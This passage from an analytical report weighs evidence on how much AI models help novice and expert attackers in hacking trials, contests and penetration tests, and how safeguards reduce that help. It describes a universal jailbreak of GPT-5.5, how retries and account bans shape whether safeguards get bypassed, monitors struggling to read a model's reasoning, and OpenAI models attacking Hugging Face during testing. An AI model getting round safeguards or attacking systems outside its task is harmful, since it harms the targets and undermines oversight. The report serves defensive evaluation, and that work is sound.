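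The same help raises the completion rate far less on a harder chain. If only 1% of those who get started can finish, increasing the share who get started from 50% to 80% lifts the completion rate from 0.5% to 0.8%, a change too small for any trial of this size to detect. This would explain how AI could help noticeably with the early questions while almost everyone still failed the harder chains.

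The part of onboarding that comes from motivation may not carry over to real attackers. A volunteer with no personal interest in the target may need encouragement to continue, but someone who has decided to commit a crime is already motivated. The part that comes from basic skills is more worrying because it could let more people get far enough to try a real attack.

#### Refusals

Half of the participants with AI access (about 39 people, if the two groups were almost equal in size) had a model refuse at least one request. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or one in five of everyone with AI access) needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

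The trial's estimates are therefore lower than the uplift the same models would have given if they had never refused. It is difficult to work out how much lower from the number of refusals, because a refusal might delay one person by thirty seconds and lead another to abandon a promising approach. The estimates probably don't reflect the deterrent effect of other safeguards, such as account bans and reports to the police, since people in an approved study have less reason than criminals to worry about them.

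### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A small trial can easily miss a large effect. Suppose 40 people attempt a task without a model and 40 attempt it with one, and the success rates are 30% and 48%. These are invented rates, chosen to give the same 18-point difference as RAND found among novices. Chance affects both percentages, and the standard error measures how much their difference would typically vary if one repeated the trial with new volunteers:

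standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.48 × 0.52/40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 21 points, on either side of the result, from about minus 3 to plus 39 points. If researchers ran many such trials and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift.

This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But zero is near one end of the interval, and the data fit an uplift of 36 points about as well as an uplift of zero, since both are 18 points from the measured value. With a range this wide, the lack of significance does not establish that the uplift is zero.

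With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval runs from about 11 to 25 points. The measured uplift is the same, but the result is now clearly significant. Ten times as many people make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

A trial's statistical power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers can calculate it before the trial, and many aim for 80%. If the true success rates are 30% without a model and 48% with one, a trial with 40 people per group has a power of a little under 40%, so it would miss the 18-point uplift more often than not. Reaching 80% would take about 115 people per group. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% with the same power would take almost 1,400 per group, far more than any published trial on hacking has had.

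RAND's trial was probably close to the smaller example. If its 157 participants were divided evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups would have about 39 people. The trial therefore could not establish whether AI helped novices a great deal with the easiest chain or not at all.

On the harder chains, almost nobody succeeded even with AI, so the uplift in completion can't be large. If none of 40 people with a model finish, for example, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 7%. RAND's results are fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable many people like the participants to complete the harder attacks in the time allowed, but the size of the uplift on the easiest chain remains very uncertain.

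Low power also distorts significant results. With 40 people per group and success rates around these levels, the measured difference must be at least about 21 points to be significant. If the true uplift is 18 points, every trial that finds a significant benefit will overstate it. Readers who see only those trials will overestimate how much models help. They would underestimate it if they took a nonsignificant result to mean that the model had no effect.

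Measuring progress in smaller steps can give a study more statistical power without more participants. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study with 38 novices, found a significant gain this way. Its participants made 101 attempts at tasks across eight scenarios, either with code assistance or with only the internet. The code-assisted group got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. It also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A lead in at least seven would happen about 3.5% of the time if each task were equally likely to favour either group.

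Those novices averaged between two and three attempts each, and each attempt was scored as a count of steps rather than a yes or no. This helps explain how such a small study could detect an effect. The interval is still wide, and an effect at its lower end, about a sixth of a step, would make little practical difference to an attacker.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing future measurements on bottleneck tasks. This makes statistical sense because researchers can learn more from a stage that some participants pass and others fail than from a whole attack that nearly everyone fails.

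### Reading programs with and without a model

A third experiment tested one skill, reverse engineering, instead of a whole attack. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled version, without the code its programmers wrote. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to study malicious software. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper by Basque, Doria and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, compared 24 self-described experts with 24 self-described novices.

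Each participant worked on two programs of about 450 lines, one with a model and one without. Unlike Meta, the researchers chose at random which program came with the model and varied the order. Participants used a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like readable code. They could read this code but not run it. For the program that came with the model, the decompiler also had a chat window and six AI functions, such as summarising a piece of code or suggesting names for its variables. The models were from the GPT-4o generation and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

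Afterwards, participants wrote an explanation of how to obtain a hidden flag. Two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 753 of 768 individual points. The main outcome was the "understanding rate", the score divided by the minutes spent.

Novices' understanding scores averaged 0.04 points per minute without a model and 0.07 with one. The researchers calculated a 98% increase from the unrounded figures. The *p*-value was 0.03, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the model had no effect. Over 70 minutes, roughly the average time people took, the rounded rates correspond to 2.8 and 4.9 points out of 8. Experts improved only slightly, and their gain was not statistically significant.

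The outcome was points earned per minute, which leaves some doubt about what novices gained, because a higher rate can come from understanding more or from stopping sooner. For example, a person who gives up after ten minutes with one point has a rate of 0.10, while one who earns all eight points in 90 minutes has a rate of 0.09.

#### Experts redistributed their time

The model did change how experts worked. It quickly identified standard algorithms, such as common encoding and compression methods, and experts with a model were much faster than those without on four functions of this kind. They were much slower on two functions that the researchers had written for the test. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, describes this as "redistribution, not acceleration" and says the experts spent the time they saved on the unusual parts of the program.

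Models also misled three participants who asked them to look for vulnerabilities, by reporting a flaw that did not exist. All three included the flaw in their explanations, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function said to contain it. People who used the vulnerability-finding feature more also tended to understand the program less. Poor understanding may partly explain the heavier use, because a person who is stuck has more reason to ask.

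Basque and colleagues found misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 explanations, but half of those 20 came from people working without a model. They traced only the three invented flaws to a model's suggestion. EURECOM's summary therefore overstates how often models misled people when it reports that their suggestions led people to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions.

The model helped novices understand what a program did, but it was unreliable at finding the flaw an attacker would need. Later models are far better at finding flaws, as their results on hacking tasks show, so this limit has probably weakened a great deal.

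#### Did experience with models help?

Basque and colleagues found no correlation between people's earlier experience with using models for reverse engineering and how quickly they understood the programs. This seems to conflict with the view of Paskov and colleagues' interviewee, who expected complete beginners to get little from a model. The two may be compatible, because everyone in the experiment had used a model for reverse engineering before and could run the AI functions with a click. Training may matter more when a person has to decide what to ask in an empty chat window.

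How people used the model seemed to matter. Nine of the ten fastest participants asked all their questions about a piece of code the first time they looked at it, usually starting by asking for a summary. The slowest ten asked about twice as many questions per function. But the experiment did not assign these habits at random, so quick learners may simply have needed fewer questions.

### Do models level skill?

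The less skilled group gained more in all three experiments. This fits the skill-levelling hypothesis that a model narrows the gap between beginners and experienced people by supplying what beginners lack. If the hypothesis holds for hacking, models will mainly increase the number of capable attackers and do less to strengthen the best ones.

| | Wan and colleagues | Basque and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
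|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 48 | 157 |
| Less skilled group | Technical staff outside security | About 2 years of reverse engineering | Novices |
| More skilled group | Offensive security experts | About 6 years of reverse engineering | Technical participants |
| Outcome | Phases completed | Understanding per minute | Completion of easiest chain |
| Change for less skilled | +22% | +98% | +18 points |
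| Change for more skilled | −6% | Little change | +5 points |

All three studies found a larger gain for the less skilled group, but this could be chance. If models helped both groups equally, each study would still have about a one-in-two chance of showing that result, so all three would show it about one time in eight. Meta's result is also weaker evidence than the other two. Novices learn more from an hour's practice than experts do, so the fixed order could have produced a bigger improvement among novices even if the model had been useless.

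Comparing two gains is harder than measuring one, because the uncertainty in both adds up. In the earlier example, 40 novices per group go from 30% to 48%. If 40 technical participants per group went from 50% to 55%, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger, but the 95% interval for that difference would run from about minus 17 to plus 43. A trial of this size could easily miss real levelling or show it where there is none. Aguirre and colleagues describe their own evidence on this point as limited.

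Basque and colleagues have the strongest result for novices, but their comparison with experts is weaker. They found a significant gain for novices and no significant gain for experts, which doesn't establish that the two gains differ, since the first could be just above the threshold for significance and the second just below it. They also concluded that novices with a model reached expert level because they found no significant difference between the two groups. With 24 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

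A model can also help some people much more than others, which an average doesn't show. Basque and colleagues ranked all 48 participants by how quickly they understood the program they studied with a model's help. Five of the top ten were novices, but so were nine of the bottom ten. The model may have brought some novices up to expert speed while others remained far behind. The share of novices who reach a useful level of skill is a better guide than the average gain to how many new attackers a model might create.

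Despite these weaknesses, the studies show similar patterns in where models helped. Novices at Meta saved time mainly on phases they would have finished fairly soon anyway. In the reverse-engineering experiment, the clearest savings were on standard algorithms that anyone can look up, and at RAND, novices gained most on the opening questions. Early models seem to have been best at the familiar parts of the work, which experienced people could already do quickly. That would narrow the gap between novices and experts on easy tasks and give very little uplift to anybody on hard ones.

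Experts could also lose time checking answers they did not need. EURECOM compares its findings with a randomised trial by METR, in which experienced software developers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Models narrow the gap between novices and experts in this way only if they are weaker than the experts who use them. A model that knows more than the expert, or can test its own ideas, could help both groups with the hardest steps.

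### How quickly the results date

Llama 3 405B came out in July 2024, and models from the following year were far better at hacking tasks. Basque and colleagues presented their results in February 2026, when the GPT-4o generation was nearly two years old. RAND was faster, but its trial still took almost nine months from start to publication on 28 May 2026. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models could complete would have grown almost fourfold in that period. Sperisen and colleagues soon reported that agents could solve the challenges RAND's volunteers had failed to solve. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two GPT-6 models had beaten AISI's most difficult range by December.

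Researchers can't update a trial the way they can update a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new volunteers, who would by then have more experience with AI than the original ones. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people often confuse how well users can apply a model to a task today with how well they could apply it a few years after its release. A trial measures the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know the second.

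A trial's records can show why it found little uplift. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the conversations from a 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory biology. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that newer models were more accurate. This matters for hacking too, because a better model can give novices more accurate advice even if they are no more skilled than before.

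A finding of no uplift goes out of date sooner than a finding of substantial uplift, because a newer model may help novices even if an older one did not. If the older model did help them, a more capable one will probably help at least as much, unless its developer has tightened the safeguards.

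## People, assisted teams and autonomous agents on the same challenges

Researchers can compare unassisted people, people using models, and autonomous agents on the same targets, which is faster than running a randomised trial. Hacking contests make this fairly inexpensive, because the players turn up anyway and a program does the scoring. But researchers don't randomly assign who gets help, so differences between the people may explain part of any gap in scores.

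### RAND's re-test

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's randomised trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the volunteers in the trial had been allowed up to eight hours. Model fees for all the challenges totalled less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only to get the agent past frozen programs.

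The re-test, which came out four weeks after the trial, suggests that the harder attack chains seemed out of reach for novices with AI help because of the chatbots of August 2025 and the way people used them. The trial is still useful as a baseline, because Aguirre and colleagues found that almost nobody completed the harder chains without AI. An agent with simple instructions now completes all of them, so the uplift on those chains is close to 100 percentage points for anyone who can install and run the agent.

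The researchers operated the agent themselves, so they tested instructions that a novice could write rather than what novices actually do. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find the installation daunting, although a chatbot can help with that too. One model also saved time and money by building on another model's progress on the same target, so a fresh attempt might cost more than some of the reported figures. On a real network, a second attacker could similarly benefit from a break-in that the owner had not fully cleaned up.

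The models were newer than those in the trial, and they worked as agents instead of answering questions in a chat window. RAND's results can't separate the effects of these two changes. A university contest helps somewhat to separate them, because people and agents there used the same models.

### A contest with the same models on both sides

Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM Research, studied a 24-hour contest on the university's campus. A security firm helped write the 17 challenges for the event, so nobody had published solutions. Of the 95 people who competed, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never played in a capture-the-flag contest. The participants could use a chat assistant that offered three Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran each model in four scaffolds and gave each of the twelve resulting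 agent configurations up to three attempts at each challenge.

The best configuration, a commercial security agent running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $96 in model fees. The human players also had AI help, so the result compares two ways of using the same models.

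Picking the best of twelve configurations somewhat overstates the agents' performance. The worst solved one challenge, and seven solved four or fewer. But a user would not have needed much expertise to choose well, because Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary product not designed for hacking contests, would have come third.

#### The person as the bottleneck

The researchers collected 2,299 chat messages to find out why people got less from the models than the agents did. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short request such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically ran it and sent back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions.

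A player who mainly passes messages between the model and the computer is doing work that an agent does faster and without forgetting to include error messages. The best players added something the model lacked, such as a theory about the challenge or an observation about how a server behaved.

People who had used AI on more security challenges succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome the researchers could establish, compared with 27% for less experienced users. Novice AI users also accounted for 91% of the cases in which the model's safety rules interfered with the work, sometimes because of how they had worded a harmless request. Tang and colleagues report that asking again until an answer looked right, which they compare to playing a slot machine, succeeded 13% of the time.

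Security knowledge alone did not determine how much of a bottleneck a person was. Among participants with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached middling or high scores and 91% solved more than one challenge. Among those with neither security knowledge nor AI experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. One player with no experience in any category asked for explanations, used them in later requests, and finished with the second-highest score among the complete beginners.

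These comparisons are not randomised, and some of the subgroups are tiny. People with more AI experience may also be better at solving problems in general. The chat window was probably part of the bottleneck, because people had to copy everything into and out of it, while the strongest agents could install tools and run commands directly.

#### Where people still helped

Agents did better than people overall, but people's solve rate on reverse-engineering challenges was about ten percentage points higher. Agents tended to repeat a failed approach until their budget ran out. In one case, the agent kept trying to open a graphical program on a machine that had no screen.

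The developers of the best agent later went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional hints, which Tang and colleagues call "pair hacking". On the program that needed a screen, a person with relevant experience told the agent to read the code instead of running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking more widely. With a few minutes of expert help, the agent solved that challenge and one other, which raised its score to 5,700 points and would have won the contest. However, the developers already knew which challenges had defeated the agent, an advantage no team had during the contest, so the comparison favours the agent.

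A larger student contest gave a similar ordering. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, analysed 22 teams that each solved at least one of 16 challenges over ten days in 2025. The 17 teams that steered a model by hand solved an average of 2.7 challenges, two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three teams that combined the methods averaged 7.7. The teams chose their own method, so the ones that built agents may have been stronger to begin with. The best team steering by hand solved eight, more than either agent team.

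### NeuroGrid

Everyone in those two studies could use a model, so neither has a baseline without AI. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025, had 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight, counting only those that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, a report by the training company that ran the contest, gives these ratios between the assisted and human-only teams:

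| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Hack The Box calculated the figure of 3.2 by dividing the assisted teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate on each challenge, then averaging the ratios. Challenges that hardly anyone solves can have a big effect on this average. Suppose the assisted and human-only teams' rates are 50% and 40% on one challenge, and 5% and 1% on another. The ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average about 3.1, although the assisted teams have solved only a third more in total.

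Teams that solved nothing also widen the gap. Only 441 of the 958 human-only teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 87 of the 120 assisted teams. Among teams that solved at least one, assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. This ratio is probably closer to the effect of AI on serious competitors, because casual entrants who try one puzzle and leave are likely to be rarer among teams that connected an agent. It may be a little too low, because it leaves out any benefit to teams that would have solved nothing without an agent.

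#### Why the two columns run in opposite directions

The advantage in solve rate shrinks towards the top of the rankings, while the advantage in speed grows. Both trends make sense if strong teams can solve most challenges without an agent and mostly save time by using one. The solve-rate advantage also shrinks because it is measured as a ratio, and teams that already solve 60% of the challenges can't improve by more than a factor of 1.67.

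Among lower-ranked teams, as in RAND's trial, the speed comparison can include slow teams that finished only because they had help. Suppose ten out of a hundred teams solve a challenge unaided, each in two hours. With an agent, those ten take one hour each, and another fifteen finish in three hours. The solve rate rises from 10% to 25%, but the solvers' median time also rises, from two hours to three, even though no team became slower.

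The same effect may explain why two reports disagree about the speed of ordinary teams. Hack The Box compares medians and reports that, among all teams that solved a challenge, assisted teams were 43% faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average. Both could be true if a minority of assisted teams took a very long time, which would raise the mean much more than the median.

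The rankings are a poor guide to experience, however, because Hack The Box sorted teams by how they finished and then treated the whole field as "early career" and the top 5% as "elite". A beginner with an excellent agent would count as elite. The data therefore can't support IT Brief New Zealand's headline, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), and the solve rates, if anything, suggest the opposite.

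Teams in NeuroGrid chose whether to use agents, although Hack The Box calls the event a "controlled comparison". The company also doesn't explain how it kept language models out of the human-only teams, and any secret use would have narrowed the gap. Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and in its report it urges security executives to invest in training and in staff who can direct AI. That commercial interest is a reason to rely more on the counts of solved challenges, which are harder to slant, than on the headline ratio.

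#### The very best teams

The top human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the top assisted team solved 32. There were three challenges that no assisted team solved. There were eight times as many human-only teams, which weakens the evidence that they were stronger. Even if the two groups had been equally strong, the best team would probably have come from the larger one.

Results from later contests are mixed. Pogorelec (2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*) reported in August that people still led Hack The Box's benchmarks, although assisted teams were faster. Woollacott (2026, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*) reported that more teams were completing all the challenges and median times were falling. At the July 2026 final of Codegate, a South Korean contest, an "AI hacker" came 18th in the general division, according to 유 (2026,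 *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*).

An agent's ranking also depends on when the contest ends. Anthropic reports that in a June 2025 contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was fourth, but solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. An agent described by its developers in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) was sixth overall after three hours of another contest, when they paused it. A short contest favours speed, but an attacker with weeks to spare may care more about which problems the agent can eventually solve.

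### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on the live computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines, rather than on contest challenges, which are built to have a solution. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. They also tested six existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to other agents and a separate module checks their findings.

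Everyone started with a list of permitted addresses and a student-level account. Each valid finding earned points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit, plus between one and eight points for its severity. Confirming a flaw without exploiting it scored less. For example, a critical flaw rated 3 for finding and 5 for exploiting would earn 16 points if the participant exploited it and 10 if they only confirmed it.

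| Participant | Valid findings | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | 1st |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 7th |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 11th |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 | 13th |

The study's two best-known results come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. Cheap help and near-expert help were both available in 2025, but this study doesn't show one system providing both.

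The stronger version of ARTEMIS would have come second on severity alone and third on technical difficulty alone, so its second place does not depend much on the scoring rule. The small sample is a bigger problem. An agent only as good as a typical professional from this group would still finish first or second out of eleven about 18% of the time, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for meaningful significance tests.

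Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their web browsers refused to load its pages. It could also run up to eight agents in parallel to investigate several leads at once, while one professional noted a promising server and never went back to it.

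All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so agents can probably do much more now than these results show. Constantin reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. Nobody has published a similar comparison between models of that generation and professionals on a real network.

### Uplift when the model does the work

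In a chatbot trial, a user's skill affects both what they can do alone and how well they use the chatbot. With a capable agent, the second effect becomes much smaller. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time no matter who starts it. A novice who would succeed 5% of the time alone gains 85 percentage points, and an expert who would succeed 80% of the time alone gains 10. The novice gains more because they started from a lower success rate, but both now have the same chance of success, so a network defender has equal reason to fear either of them.

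Potential attackers then differ in whether they can get the model, whether they can pay for it and whether they want to attack anyone. In an invented example, 100,000 people want to break into a company and 1,000 of them have the skill. If an agent makes the skill unnecessary, and half of the 100,000 can get and afford one, the number of capable attackers rises from 1,000 to about 50,000. The increase would be that large only if skill were the one thing the others lacked.

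The amount spent varies widely. RAND's challenges cost less than $20, but *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* mentions a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits at one European contest in October 2025. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of computing power brought a roughly equal gain on simulated networks, as on single tasks, with no levelling off in the range tested. An attacker with more money therefore gets further, though each additional gain costs more than the last.

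Access also includes the scaffold, the software around the model. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models in a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, but Booz Allen also found that an inexpensive scaffold could overturn the ranking. Knowing which scaffold to use is still an advantage, although downloading good software takes much less time than learning to write it.

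### What the user still has to supply

These studies give good evidence that skill matters less for the technical work they tested. The evidence is weaker for a whole criminal operation, because the researchers and contest organisers had already done some of the attacker's work.

The targets in these tests had already been chosen, whereas a real attacker has to find an organisation that is both vulnerable and worth attacking. Agents can check many systems quickly, but they don't always recognise what they are looking at. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them in at least one attempt. Its main difficulty had been knowing where to look, so a user who can direct its search will get more out of it. Results also depend on the access an agent starts with. In Booz Allen's test, Claude Mythos was the only model that took over the network without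 a stolen employee password.

Some obstacles are outside the computer. At the Insomni'hack contest, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved an eight-gigabyte file that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and persuading the organisers in person to give something away. Most cyberattacks don't involve such obstacles, but an attacker who has to deceive an employee face to face can't delegate that to an agent.

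Staying hidden is a more general problem. The university's IT staff knew about the ARTEMIS study and approved suspicious actions they would normally block, and nobody defended RAND's targets. A novice may not notice when an agent is doing something conspicuous. Five of the 11 findings from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were wrong or duplicates, which earned no points but carried no penalty. On a defended network, following up such findings would increase the risk of discovery. Attackers also have to hide their identity, which none of the studies tested.

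None of them measured whether a break-in would make money, either. A thief has to find a buyer for stolen data, or persuade the victim to pay and then collect the money without getting caught. This takes contacts and knowledge of criminal markets, which a complete beginner usually lacks. An established fraudster who has never been able to hack may therefore gain the most from an agent. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a think-tank report, also predicts that such agents will bring advanced attacks within reach of criminal groups and states with fewer resources. Someone who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to make a profit.

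An attacker can also lose an AI agent's help more easily than a learned skill. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* points out that good results with AI don't mean the user has learned to do the work. The difference doesn't matter to the victim during an attack, but an attacker who has learned nothing from the agent returns to their unassisted level as soon as their account is closed, unless another model is available.

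## How safeguards and restricted access change the uplift

AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards before the model took over the Zero Energy network. A criminal with an ordinary subscription gets the same model with its safeguards on, and may lose the account partway through an attack. Most capability tests estimate how much a model could add to an attacker's skill without safeguards or account bans. The product on sale adds less, and there is much less public evidence about how much it adds.

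### From capability to net uplift

Suppose a novice would succeed at an attack 5% of the time with a search engine and ordinary tools, and 75% of the time with a model that never refused. The uplift without safeguards is 70 percentage points. If safeguards stop the novice from getting useful help nine times out of ten, the success rate is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 5% = 12%, and the net uplift is 7 points. In general, if blocked users do as well as they would have done without the model,

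net uplift = uplift without safeguards × chance of getting the help

A person's chance of getting help from a model depends partly on how many times they can try. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who makes twenty attempts has an 88% chance of getting help at least once. Closing an account after a few suspicious requests can therefore matter more than making each refusal slightly more reliable.

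A safeguard that misses most individual requests can still interrupt most long attacks. If an attack takes 50 requests and each has a 95% chance of going through, all 50 go through only about 8% of the time.

Both calculations assume that each request succeeds or fails independently. This assumption doesn't hold for someone with a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards on every kind of prohibited request. Anyone who has one gets help nearly every time until the developer fixes the problem or closes the account.

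### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

A model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as one that can't do it. CAISI says it disabled the system-level safeguards on American models to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum capability. Developers also need the score without safeguards to decide how strong the safeguards have to be. That score stays relevant if the safeguards fail or somebody steals the model, while a score with safeguards on can go out of date as soon as the developer changes them.

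To measure net uplift, a researcher would need to test the product as customers get it, including monitoring and bans. The study would need testers with realistic skill, time and determination, and a comparison group working without the model. The closest published example for hacking is RAND's randomised trial, in which half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies write detailed threat scenarios, specifying the attacker, the techniques and the stages of the attack, and use them to test safeguards.

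A cheaper design is to test one model under several safeguard settings. The biosecurity group SecureBio did this for biological misuse in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With all the production safeguards on, every version of the model refused the requests in one of the group's benchmarks. When SecureBio tested an early version without the classifiers, which are separate filters around the model, it rarely refused. The filters had therefore accounted for nearly all of that version's refusals, which a test of the finished product alone would have missed. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

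### What the layers do

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, and can block an answer to a request that the model did not refuse. Account monitoring covers a longer period, so it can detect a suspicious pattern in requests that look harmless individually. It also lets the developer ban the user, which leaves a record of real misuse. A developer can also limit access to its most capable or most permissive models to vetted users.

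According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI says it strengthened several of these layers for GPT-6 Astra by training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, adding protections against misuse, and introducing monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. However, InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it has become substantially harder for monitors to tell what the model is doing from its written reasoning, which is a possible source of warning.

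### How well safeguards have held

AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 give prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns, Digital Watch reports. Finding the jailbreak took them six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

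Six hours is very little time for a criminal group or a state agency, so the safeguards on that version would probably not have stopped a determined expert for long. The result is less informative about novices, who lack the experts' skill but might get a method that someone else had found. It also measures only whether the model gave prohibited answers, not how far a real attacker would have got before OpenAI noticed and closed the account.

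Refusals alone seem to be a weak barrier even for people with little skill. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, ten models rarely refused to help with the steps of eight attack tasks, although the same models identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Those models date from mid-2025, and leading developers have since added protections.

Some newer open-weight models have almost no effective safeguards. In the joint test by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Safeguards also barely interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For models like these, the net uplift is close to what a capability test suggests.

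During testing, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that the production safeguards were off at the time and that OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, they would have prevented the incident. This is evidence that safeguards can stop an agent that strays outside its task. Human attackers are harder to stop because they can change approach when blocked.

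Safeguards probably reduce the uplift for novices more than for experts, since bypassing them takes skill or contacts. The controlled studies suggest that models narrow the skill gap between novices and experts, and safeguards could undo some of that narrowing. This effect would last only while bypass methods remained scarce and no comparable model was available without safeguards.

### When the same request comes from a defender

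A security team is doing normal work when it asks a model to find a flaw in a program and prove that an attacker could exploit it. A criminal might use the same words. The difference is who owns the system and what the person will do with the answer, and a classifier usually can't determine either from the request.

A filter also receives far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 security requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would block 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one. A stricter filter would catch some of the remaining five malicious requests but would also block more requests from defenders.

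Knowing who the users are reduces the number of legitimate requests that are blocked. If vetted users sent nine tenths of the legitimate requests and could bypass the filter, the filter would wrongly block about 200 requests a day instead of 1,998, while remaining just as strict with everyone else.

### Vetted access

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners, who use it in Project Glasswing to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI has opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to a wider group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them, and reports that in April OpenAI was planning to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that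 those users could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard model.

OpenAI prohibits even trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. Under its newer access scheme, Daybreak, it asks users for extra identification and a professional reason for using the models. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a further model in November 2026, trained to stay within the scope set by the researchers using it. This should make accidents less likely, but it depends on the user to set an honest scope.

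Access limits have tightened as models have become more capable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards. The company later gave the model that rating and restricted access to its strongest cyber tools.

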